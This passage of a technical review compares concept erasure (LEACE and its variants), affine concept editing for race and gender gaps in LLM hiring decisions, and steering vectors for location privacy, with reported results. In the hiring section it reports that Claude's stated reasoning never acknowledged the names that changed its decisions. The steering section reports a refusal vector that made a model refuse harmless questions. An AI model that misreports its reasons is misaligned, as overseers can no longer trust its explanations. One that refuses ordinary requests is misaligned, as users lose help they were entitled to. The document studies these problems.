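Here *q* is the share of staff who are nurses, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>0</sub> are the covariances with gender among nurses and among doctors, *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>0</sub> are the average activations for the two jobs, and *ρ*<sub>1</sub> and *ρ*<sub>0</sub> are the shares of women in each. The last term exists only because gender and job are associated. LEACE makes the whole sum zero. TC-LEACE makes *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> zero and allows the last term to remain.

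The procedure is the same as LEACE's, except that it removes two lines from the whitened activations, one between the averages for female and male nurses and one between the averages for female and male doctors. The agency needs a sample of people whose job and gender it knows to fit the eraser, but it can then apply the same edit to everyone else without knowing their job or gender. After the edit, women and men in the same job have equal average activations on the fitting sample, and the remaining linear association with gender comes entirely from differences in job.

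SPLINCE, the variant of LEACE from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keeps the global goal. It makes the covariance with gender zero while leaving the covariance with the job label unchanged:

Cov(*h*′, *A*) = 0 and Cov(*h*′, *Y*) = Cov(*h*, *Y*)

SPLINCE distorts the activations the least among edits that meet both conditions. In the two-dimensional example, it leaves the same number as LEACE but scales it up so that the average nurse and the average doctor are as far apart as before. The scaling affects women and men alike, so gender is still readable within each job, which the proof shows is unavoidable when the task signal survives.

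If the agency trains a new linear classifier to its optimum on the edited activations, without regularisation, SPLINCE and LEACE give the same predictions, because the classifier can adjust for the stretching. A language model's later layers stay fixed and can't adjust this way, so SPLINCE might have an advantage there. It did better than earlier methods on the biographies and on WinoBias, a test of whether models rely on gender stereotypes when they interpret pronouns.

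### Faces

To see how much the conflict matters in practice, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, labelled with 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". In each of 85 pairs of attributes, they treated one as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. Most of the associations between paired attributes were weak, and the strongest was between smiling and high cheekbones (*β* = 0.684). Four image models, called encoders, turned each photograph into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers.

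The attackers were a linear classifier and a small neural network, trained on erased embeddings of people whose hidden attribute was known and tested on different people. For the conditional AUROC, the attackers were also given the correct task label.

After LEACE, a linear probe tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair, as the theory guarantees. On new people, linear attackers reached 0.54 to 0.55 and neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder. The conditional AUROC of the better attacker was also 0.86 to 0.90, so LEACE left more than 90% of the original conditional leakage.

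Most of that leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE isn't designed to prevent, so it isn't evidence of the conflict between the two kinds of erasure. The results for linear attackers are more relevant. With one encoder, CLIP, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached a conditional AUROC of 0.579 on average, and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations. The proof would lead us to expect an increase with *β*.

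How much LEACE reduced task performance also depended on how strongly the attribute was associated with the task. He et al. looked at the comparisons where the proof predicts problems, between people who differ in both the task label and the hidden attribute. The resulting loss in the linear classifiers' AUROC averaged only 0.011 to 0.014, but 0.031 to 0.039 for the most strongly associated third. Their formula predicted these losses from the unedited embeddings with an average error of about 0.003, so a developer could estimate the loss before erasing anything.

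TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the loss for the strongly associated pairs, without increasing conditional leakage. For the third of pairs with the weakest association, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, its improvement was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

### Chest X-rays

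The second experiment used a much stronger association and an attribute that people might really want to keep private. A hospital might share embeddings of its chest X-rays so others can train software to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Some of the X-rays show a chest tube, which drains the trapped air and reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. He and colleagues used 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of those with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so *β* was about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling was 0.886.

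These are the AUROCs for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays:

| Test | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tubes, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting tubes, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting tubes, same diagnosis, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
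| Detecting a pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack on all patients scored 0.804, well below the ceiling, but among patients with the same diagnosis the attacker could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. A hospital that checked only the all-patient score might miss this leakage and conclude that the embeddings reveal less about treatment than the diagnosis does. TC-LEACE and LEACE have almost the same conditional leakage, but TC-LEACE looks worse in the first row because it deliberately leaves imputation alone.

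TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of what the linear classifier had lost. Some of what it preserved might not be worth having, since the classifier had probably been using tubes as a shortcut. Before erasure, the classifier's pneumothorax scores predicted tube status with an AUROC of 0.909, higher than the true diagnosis would give. However, TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on X-rays without tubes (0.854 against 0.808), so it preserved more than the shortcut.

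The neural network lost very little under either method. It could apparently still use the information about the diagnosis that LEACE had hidden from the linear classifier. LEACE therefore made the authorised task harder for linear classifiers while leaving much of the private information available to nonlinear attackers.

An eraser fitted to one sample of patients never fits another exactly, which complicates comparisons on new patients. To account for this, He et al. fitted the erasers to the same embeddings that they attacked. With LEACE, a linear attacker still reached 0.530 among patients with a pneumothorax and 0.564 among those without. With TC-LEACE, the figures were 0.483 and 0.502, close to chance. This is the clearest evidence that both LEACE's objective and sampling error contribute to its remaining linear leakage.

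A third method, orthogonalisation, made the leakage worse. Other researchers had proposed it for medical embeddings. It takes the embedding of each patient with a tube and subtracts the average difference between patients with and without one. Because that difference includes the effect of pneumothorax, the subtraction shifts patients with tubes away from others with the same diagnosis. The neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another medical encoder.

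The X-ray results come from a single pair of attributes, and only 34 patients in each test set had a tube without a pneumothorax. Two other encoders showed a similar pattern, although TC-LEACE's conditional AUROC was about 0.02 higher than LEACE's with both.

### From images to a language model's decisions

The proof uses only averages, so it applies to a language model's activations as well as to image embeddings. The proof is also consistent with Belrose and colleagues' result on BERT, where much of the gap between women and men in the same profession came back once they refitted the classifier.

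He and colleagues didn't test language models, though, and their classifiers were simpler than the layers that would process an erased activation inside one. Those layers are nonlinear, so they may behave more like the small neural network than the linear classifier. If so, LEACE would harm a language model's answers less than the linear results suggest, but would also do less to stop the model from using the attribute. It is unclear whether TC-LEACE would do better.

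A language model's answers also usually contain more information than a binary label. If an employer asks for a summary of the accountant's résumé, the permitted answer might include her college, her languages and the societies she belongs to. A reader could then guess her race about as well from the summary as from the résumé, so the imputation ceiling would be close to what the résumé allows. Suppressing the inference in the model's activations would do very little for her privacy.

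An eraser's effect also depends on the data used to fit it. If an employer fits LEACE to pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, *β* = 0 because both résumés in each pair list the same qualifications. Among real applicants, the groups' average activations would still differ wherever their qualifications do, so the employer would not have achieved global erasure.

### Which differences should a task keep?

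Global erasure corresponds to a definition of fairness called *demographic parity*, which requires a system to give each group positive answers at the same rate. Task-conditional erasure corresponds to *equalised odds*, which requires equal rates only among people with the same true outcome. When outcome rates differ between groups, a useful system usually can't satisfy both definitions, so the developer has to decide which differences between groups to keep for the task.

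Medicine gives a good reason to keep some of these correlations. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a model that gave both the same average risk would be wrong about many people's risk. He et al. suggest that erasing race or sex globally from medical embeddings would suppress real differences in disease prevalence.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more broadly against treating groups identically. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men but not women, so a model that ignores gender will give someone the wrong legal advice. The researchers wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when a difference matters, and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at this. Some of the questions are about values instead of facts. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference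 Awareness?* (2026) explains that these include cases where a principle justifies different treatment and cases where it requires equal treatment. A model with no access to the attribute would presumably struggle to tell which groups a principle covers.

A task label can be accurate and still reveal something people wanted to keep private. In Stadler and colleagues' face photographs, the label "attractive" had a −0.31 correlation with the label "male". Someone who sends a photograph to a service that rates attractiveness may not expect the rating to reveal anything about their gender. Stadler and colleagues suggest that companies test whether their labels reveal especially sensitive attributes and tell users what they find.

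Labels can also result from discrimination. If the 80% and 30% were a company's past hiring rates for White and Black accountants, TC-LEACE would treat the gap as part of the task and preserve it. Global erasure would remove the gap between the two groups' average scores under a linear model, but it might do so by ranking some well-qualified applicants below less qualified ones.

Task-conditional erasure therefore seems easier to justify when the label records something that doesn't depend on who was judging, such as a collapsed lung on an X-ray. An employer hiring an accountant could condition on whether applicants hold an accounting licence instead of on whether the company hired similar people before. This would remove average racial differences among applicants with the same licence status but keep any difference in how often each group is licensed. Someone who thinks unequal access to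 education caused that difference might still want to remove it, even if that made predictions somewhat less accurate.

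## Neutralising race and gender directions in hiring decisions

The two kinds of erasure don't conflict in a paired test, where both résumés list the same qualifications. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used paired tests to compare instructions with edits to a model's activations.

The researchers made versions of as many as 120 real information technology résumés, using names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) or Todd Baker (he/him). A model read one version at a time and decided whether to interview the candidate. The gap between two groups is the difference in their interview rates, in percentage points.

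### Instructions in a simple task and a realistic one

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups, and a third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The longest, at three paragraphs, warned that a model might favour one group "even with good intentions".

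These instructions seemed to work in the simple task. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. This table shows the results for four open models when the company was Meta. The gaps are averages over the four instructions, and a positive gap means the model favoured Black candidates.

| Model | Racial gap, simple task | Racial gap, Meta | Candidates accepted, simple task | Candidates accepted, Meta |
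|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same description. The gap could be larger under a single instruction, reaching 14.9 points in Mistral. Even with the long instruction, which warned against this kind of preference, Mistral still accepted 52.8% of Black candidates and 39.8% of White candidates.

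Whenever a substantial gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about welcoming people from all backgrounds caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about as large after they deleted every such phrase. The direction can change over time, though. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit in which OpenAI's models favoured White candidates in 2023, slightly favoured Black candidates in 2024, and favoured neither in 2026. The direction can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues found that five models estimated higher salaries for men than for women with identical work histories.

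It isn't clear why a company description matters so much. In the comments on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild*, Karvonen's LessWrong post about the study, one reader suggested that a model imitates what it expects a screening system at such a company to do. Karvonen found this plausible but pointed out that it doesn't obviously explain why telling a model to accept only the top 10% of candidates also widened the gap, often from about 2 points to 10.

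Differences in acceptance rates may be a simpler explanation for part of this. In the simple task, the open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, and a slight preference for one group changes few decisions when nearly everyone gets an interview. The two models with the largest gaps were also the two whose acceptance rates fell furthest. A stricter standard leaves more candidates close to the borderline, where a name can change the decision. If so, the preference was already present in the simple task, which was a poor way to detect it. This can't explain everything, because GPT-4o accepted only about 75% of candidates in the simple task with a racial gap of about 1 point, and its gap rose to 6.6 points when its acceptance rate fell to 59%. Either way, an employer would have been wrong to rely on an instruction tested only on the simple task.

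### Reasoning about flipped decisions

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision cut Gemini's racial gap with Meta's description from about 8 points to almost zero, but the gap returned to about 7 points once the researchers added the top-10% rule. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, which used résumés without names, asking 18 models for a rationale tended to increase bias on average, though some models became less biased.

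The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched more than 1,000 responses for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o, and found no sign that race or gender had influenced a decision. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the name on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

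One of these résumés belonged to someone with about 20 years of IT experience in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model accepted her for her long experience and engineering degree, though it noted that the résumé could be more polished and that her technology might be dated. When the name was Todd Baker, it listed the same strengths and concerns but rejected him. As with the loan applicant whose religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, each explanation is reasonable on its own.

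### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks's alternative, affine concept editing, moves an activation's position along a direction to a fixed neutral value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose developed the method in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) to control whether a model refuses a request. To find directions for race and gender, Karvonen and Marks used an older collection of 116 invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, filled in with different people's details. None of the test résumés came from this collection.

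The method works in four steps, which the developer carries out separately for each layer:

1. Run the scenarios through the model and average the activations over all tokens, once for each group. For race, this gives a mean *r*<sub>+</sub> for one group and *r*<sub>−</sub> for the other.
2. Subtract one mean from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation *σ* (plus a tiny constant *ε*, to avoid dividing by zero): *d* = (*r*<sub>+</sub> − *r*<sub>−</sub>) / (*σ* + *ε*). Then scale *d* to length one to get the direction *u*.
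3. Find the neutral midpoint between the two groups' positions along *u*: *b* = ½(*r*<sub>+</sub>·*u* + *r*<sub>−</sub>·*u*).
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every token's activation *v* to the midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*. Subtract the corresponding term for gender as well.

Suppose the two groups' means lie at 3 and 1 along the race direction. The midpoint is 2. If the activation at "Spelman" lies at 2.7, the edit moves it by 0.7, to 2. An activation that already lies at 2 doesn't move at all. After the edit every token has the same position along the line, so the later layers can't use that position to distinguish one applicant from another. (If the race and gender directions overlap, the two corrections interfere slightly.)

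Belrose and colleagues' concept scrubbing needs a label for every token, which is hard to provide for race. Karvonen and Marks gave every token the label of the whole text. In two scenarios that differ only in the person's details, the tokens before those details are identical, so they cancel out when one mean is subtracted from the other. Including them makes the difference between the means smaller, but step 2 rescales it.

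### Why zero is a bad target

An older method, directional ablation, sets the activation's position along the direction to zero. In the example, this would move the activation by 2.7 instead of 0.7, and it would move even a neutral activation by 2. Zero lies outside the range between the two groups, so the later layers receive a value that would rarely occur for anyone.

The damage depends on how far from zero the activations normally lie. If the two means were at 103 and 101, an activation at 102.7 would still move by 0.7 to reach the midpoint, but by 102.7 to reach zero. Marshall and colleagues argue that zero has no special meaning for most concepts, because typical activations are far from it. On Hermes Eagle, a recurrent language model, directional ablation produced strings of digits and broken words, while affine editing produced coherent text.

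Karvonen and Marks saw a similar difference between models. In preliminary tests, zeroing the race and gender directions worked on Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect the cause is Gemma 3's exceptionally large activations.

The scaling in step 2 also helped preserve Gemma 3's general ability, but it has a drawback that Karvonen and Marks do not discuss. Without scaling, *u* would point along the difference between the group means, and moving everyone to the same position along *u* would make the means equal on the scenarios, which is the condition for linear guardedness. Scaling changes the direction of *u*, so the edit can leave the means unequal. In the earlier LEACE example, the means differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The scaled direction is (0.5, 1), and after the edit the means still differ by (0.4, −0.2).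 The edit shrinks the difference between the groups, but a linear probe may still be able to detect race from what is left. LEACE avoids this problem because it undoes its whitening before it subtracts anything.

### What the edit achieved

The edited models still received the instructions against bias, so the experiment compares instructions alone with instructions plus editing. The name columns use the same prompts as the Meta results above. For the college columns, the researchers removed the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same two cities. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, shows how much general ability the models lost through editing.

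| Model | Names: gap before | Names: gap after | Colleges: gap before | Colleges: gap after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | 73.19% | 69.48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 75.67% | 75.19% |

In tests with a description of General Motors and the top-10% rule, racial gaps fell from between 2.5 and 5.8 points to below 1 point in all four models. Across all the tests, the average gaps were mostly under 1 point, and the largest remaining gap was 2.4 points in favour of women in Mistral.

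The college result is the most relevant one for the accountant from Spelman. The race direction came from scenarios about people's stated race and names, not from colleges, yet removing it eliminated most of the advantage that Howard and Morehouse gave. This is good evidence that the models had mostly been using the colleges as a cue to race, rather than responding to other differences between them. The college's name stayed on the résumé, and the model could presumably still answer questions about it. The edit overshot slightly in Gemma 3 12B, where candidates from Georgetown and Emory then did better under all four instructions.

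The limit of 2.5 points applies only to averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Meta's description and the instruction about hidden assumptions, Gemma 3 12B accepted women 5.4 points more often than men after the edit, up from 3.6 points before it. Under the long instruction, the edited model accepted men 3.2 points more often. These figures are noisy, since one percentage point is only about two decisions. But an employer will normally use a single instruction, so the average is a poor guide to the gap its applicants would face.

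### Changes in who gets an interview

Editing also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple task, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. With Meta's description, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%, and Gemma 3 12B's rose from 53.5% to 67.0%.

Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. This explanation fits the results for Mistral, which accepted about 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black ones before the edit and about 33% of both afterwards, as if the edit had only removed an advantage for Black candidates. But Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rates rose more than the explanation predicts, from 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black ones to 67% of both. Only raising White candidates to the same rate as Black ones would have left both at 59%. With the General Motors description and the top-10% rule, Gemma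 accepted about 59% of candidates before the edit and 74% after it, so the edit made it follow the rule even less closely.

Gemma 3 12B also lost the most on MMLU, so the edit probably affected more than race and gender in this model. Judging by the other three models, such damage isn't inevitable. But a developer would have to check each model, and would have missed the problem here by measuring only the gap.

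### A race subspace that transferred poorly

A few months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried something similar with less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on made-up applicants to universities and jobs. Each profile gave a few qualifications, such as grades and recommendation letters, and a name that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant.

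The bias score is the standard deviation of the model's yes-or-no decisions on the same profile across the four races, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It runs from 0, when race never changes a decision, to 50, when the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions and 8.55 on hiring, mostly because it favoured White and Asian applicants.

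Instructions did even worse here than in Karvonen and Marks's study. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring score to 20.34, and telling it that this was very important made it reject everyone. Llama accepted nearly everyone. Models this small often follow instructions badly, so these results are weak evidence about larger ones.

To find where Gemma represented race, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search. It takes two applicants, a source *s* and a target *t*, and copies part of the source's activation into the target's:

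*h*′ = *P*<sup>⊥</sup>*h*<sub>t</sub> + *Ph*<sub>s</sub>

*P* keeps the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace, and *P*<sup>⊥</sup> keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace so that the model's decision after the copy matches the decision it would make if the target had the source's name. This selects for a subspace that affects how the model uses the name, which a probe can't guarantee. The best subspace had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and produced the matching decision up to 85% of the time.

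They then replaced each applicant's activation within the subspace with the average over all races, which extends the neutral midpoint to four groups and many dimensions. Gemma's bias score fell by 57% on admissions and 38% on hiring, while its acceptance rates rose by only 5 and 2 points. Zeroing the subspace instead of averaging worked on admissions, but on hiring it made the model reject everyone. Zeroing 500 random dimensions had the same effect, so the rejections probably had nothing to do with race. For Llama, averaging reduced bias by 32% on admissions but didn't help on hiring.

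Editing the subspace from admissions also reduced Gemma's bias score in hiring, by 63%. But when the same admissions profiles were written as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit lowered the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit did no better than replacing the entire activation with an average.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and took their directions from invented scenarios partly to test whether they would carry over to real résumés. The directions did carry over, and several differences between the studies might explain why. A single direction averaged over many kinds of scenario is less likely to pick up the quirks of one prompt format than a 500-dimensional subspace trained on one template. Karvonen and Marks also used models four to thirteen times larger and edited every layer and every token, whereas Nguyen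 and Tan edited only the final token at one layer. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it's hard to tell which ones a developer would need to copy.

### What the comparison leaves open

Later research has produced more evidence that instructions fail than that editing works. Hoffstedde and colleagues found much the same failure with Japanese résumés, but they could not edit activations because most of their models were closed. The work covered here includes no independent test of editing on new résumés. In related work, *DSO* (2025) finds that existing steering methods struggle to equalise outcomes between groups, and uses reinforcement learning to search for a better linear edit.

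The study also covered only two races, two genders and one kind of decision, on résumés from one industry. The prompts contained no detailed job description because, as Karvonen explained on LessWrong, the candidates' skills varied so much that most would have been unsuitable for any particular job. A detailed one might reduce the influence of names by giving the model better reasons to choose between candidates, or increase it by making the standard stricter. The researchers didn't check whether age, disability or other attributes began to matter more after the edit. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) finds that reducing one bias can worsen others.

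Karvonen and Marks also didn't train a new probe on the edited activations to test whether it could still detect race or gender. This isn't a flaw in their argument, because they were trying to equalise decisions, not remove the concepts from the model. But equal decisions are weak evidence that an attribute is gone. In Tripathy and Buckmann's study, the unedited Gemma 3 12B also had equal approval rates, yet training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer could make it consistently biased.

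A comparison with résumés that contain no name would also be useful. If the edit removes only race and gender, the edited model should make the same decision about Tamika Williams and Todd Baker as the original model makes about the same résumé without a name or pronouns. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests instructions against this standard. Telling models to ignore race and gender mostly reduced the gaps between groups, but it moved their answers further from those they gave when the prompt left that information out. Gemma 3 12B's higher acceptance rate after editing could be a similar side effect.

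Finally, Karvonen and Marks didn't compare editing with fine-tuning, which also requires access to the weights. Karvonen expects that fine-tuning on the invented scenarios would achieve little, because the models already treated the groups equally there. Affine editing only needs the activations for the two groups to differ, which they still did in those scenarios. Fine-tuning would need examples on which the model is visibly biased, which a developer would first have to find.

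## Steering vectors and their side effects

A steering vector pushes every activation by the same amount, whereas affine concept editing, which narrowed the gaps between groups in hiring decisions, moves every activation to the same position along a direction. Developers mostly use steering vectors to change what a model writes, such as how long its answers are or how often it refuses. Steering is therefore a natural candidate for stopping a model from stating an inference, but it is less obviously suited to removing the inference.

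### Making and adding a steering vector

In the standard recipe, which Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) follow in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, the developer writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer at the end. To make a model withhold people's home towns, each pair might ask where the writer of a comment lives and offer two lettered options, one that names a town and one that declines to say. One prompt ends with the letter for declining, and the other ends with the letter for naming the town. The developer runs both through the model, saves the activation at that letter in one layer, and averages the differences over all the pairs:

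*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*p*, *y*<sub>+</sub>) − *h*(*p*, *y*<sub>−</sub>)]

Here *p* is the question, *y*<sub>+</sub> is the answer that declines and *y*<sub>−</sub> is the answer that names the town. Everything the two prompts share cancels out. (The letter for declining should vary from pair to pair, or *v* will partly represent the letter.)

When the model answers real questions, the developer replaces *h* with *h + αv* at the chosen layer. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a large *α* can make the text incoherent while a small one may do nothing, so developers usually have to search for a layer and a strength that work. Even then, the same vector can affect one input more than another. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, its effect depends on the activation it is added to and on how later layers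 process the result.

Suppose the activations for two comments lie at 3 and 1 along some direction. Affine concept editing would move both to 2, and directional ablation would move both to 0, removing the difference between them. A steering vector that subtracts 2 moves them to 1 and −1, which are as far apart as before. A probe that separated them before would still do so if its threshold were lowered by 2.

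Adding the same vector to every activation destroys no information at that layer, because subtracting the vector would restore the original. Steering works by changing how later layers respond, and the result isn't always what the developer intended. For example, when Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards "no information", it backfired.

### Steering only when necessary

A vector that makes a model decline to name home towns might also make it decline to explain hook turns. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to every input of a small Qwen model, the model even refused a request to name two countries that use the euro.

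Their solution, conditional activation steering, uses a second vector, *c*, to decide whether to intervene:

*h*′ = *h + αv* if sim(*h*, *c*) > *θ*, and *h*′ = *h* otherwise

The similarity, sim, measures how closely *h* lines up with *c*. To make *c* for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 of them, paired each with a harmless request, and found the direction along which the activations for the two sets differed most. An automated search then chose the layer and the threshold *θ*. In some layers, a low similarity triggers the steering instead. Once the condition is met, steering continues for the rest of the answer. With the condition in place, the Qwen model answered the question about the euro, although the first "country" it named was the European Union.

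A developer can also combine several conditions, so that the model declines a request that matches any of them. For the commuter in Melbourne, the condition might be that someone asks where the writer of a text lives. A visitor's question about hook turns wouldn't meet that condition, so the model would answer normally.

Later methods make finer adjustments. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies the steering strength with the input instead of switching the vector on or off, and *GAPS* (2026) sets the adjustment separately for each coordinate of the activation. All of them still depend on recognising which inputs to steer, which is harder when the right answer is a matter of degree.

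### How much detail a photograph calls for

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, and it can sometimes work out where someone took a photograph from small details in the background. A person who shares a picture of their living room probably doesn't want strangers to learn the address. A tourist who uploads a picture of a famous tower probably does want its name. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, note that other researchers have proposed a blanket restriction on disclosing locations, which would protect the first person but be useless to the second. Their own benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, contains photographs that people have labelled with the amount of detail a model should give:

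- A: no location, or nothing more specific than a continent
- B: a country or city
- C: an exact place, such as a named landmark or an address

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, used 1,198 of these photographs to develop and test a form of conditional steering. They used 717 to build the method, 238 to tune it and 243 to test it. Each time, they asked the model where the photograph was taken and told it to choose an appropriate level of detail.

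Without intervention, four models chose the right level for only 28% to 47% of the test photographs, while always withholding the location would have been right for 40%. Linear probes on the activations just before the answer predicted the right level 54% to 59% of the time, so the activations contain information that a developer could use to choose a level. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models already represented which level was appropriate, because the probes learned from hundreds of human labels that the models never saw.

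### The router and the two vectors

Chen and colleagues' method first uses a router to choose a level, and then steers the model towards it. The router works as follows:

1. Run the model on the photograph and the question, and save the activation *h* at the last token of the prompt.
2. Using the labelled photographs, compute the average activation for each level: *μ*<sub>A</sub>, *μ*<sub>B</sub> and *μ*<sub>C</sub>.
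3. Scale *μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub> and *μ*<sub>B</sub> − *μ*<sub>C</sub> to length one, add them, and scale the sum to length one. This gives a single direction *a* that runs from "exact place" to "no location".
4. Score the new photograph by its position along that direction, measured from the overall average: *u* = (*h* − *h̄*)·*a*.
5. Compare *u* with two thresholds. Choose A if it is at or above the higher one, C if it is below the lower one, and B otherwise.

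For Qwen3.5 4B, the thresholds were 0.37 and 0.06. If the living room scored 0.5 and the tower scored −0.4, the router would choose A for the living room and C for the tower. For Llama 3.2 11B, the thresholds were 2.548 and 2.540, so close that the router probably chose B for very few photographs. A router that never chose B could be right on at most 80% of the test set.

The steering vectors come from a different grouping of the same photographs. Chen and colleagues had each model answer without steering, and GPT-4o-mini judged how specific each answer was. They averaged the activations over the words of the answers at each level, then subtracted:

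*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub> and *v*<sub>C</sub> = *m*<sub>C</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>

The *m*s are the averages for answers that *gave* each level of detail, whereas the router's *μ*s are the averages for photographs that *should* get it. If the router chooses A, the method makes the answer vaguer by adding a multiple of *v*<sub>A</sub> as the model generates each word. If it chooses C, the method makes the answer more specific by adding a multiple of *v*<sub>C</sub>. If it chooses B, the method does nothing, so a model that would have given the photograph's exact address still gives it.

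### Comparison with prompts and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues compared this "route-and-steer" method with four alternatives. The first was no intervention. The second added a privacy policy to the prompt, explaining when to withhold a location and when to name it. The third, constant steering, pushed every answer towards less detail. The fourth, fine-tuning, trained a small set of extra weights on 605 example answers that GPT-4o-mini had written to match the human labels.

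The last column of this table gives the percentage of photographs labelled A for which the model named at least a country.

| Model | Method | Right level (%) | Too specific (%) | Too vague (%) | Location named when it should be withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | No intervention | 39.9 | 23.0 | 37.0 | 54.1 |
| | Privacy prompt | 39.5 | 18.1 | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| | Constant steering | 43.0 | 19.0 | 38.0 | 45.4 |
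| | Fine-tuning | 51.4 | 19.3 | 29.2 | 43.9 |
| | Route-and-steer | 54.1 | 16.9 | 28.9 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | No intervention | 47.3 | 43.6 | 9.1 | 82.7 |
| | Privacy prompt | 48.8 | 41.7 | 9.5 | 86.6 |
| | Constant steering | 50.0 | 34.7 | 15.3 | 75.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 64.2 | 13.2 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| | Route-and-steer | 58.5 | 30.7 | 10.8 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | No intervention | 38.7 | 40.7 | 20.6 | 83.7 |
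| | Privacy prompt | 35.4 | 23.9 | 40.7 | 57.1 |
| | Constant steering | 44.4 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 60.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 60.5 | 12.3 | 27.2 | 26.5 |
| | Route-and-steer | 54.3 | 28.0 | 17.7 | 53.1 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | No intervention | 33.0 | 26.2 | 40.8 | 61.7 |
| | Privacy prompt | 37.6 | 17.4 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| | Constant steering | 38.0 | 19.2 | 42.7 | 47.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 48.6 | 28.0 | 23.5 | 64.3 |
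| | Route-and-steer | 54.1 | 18.8 | 27.1 | 33.7 |

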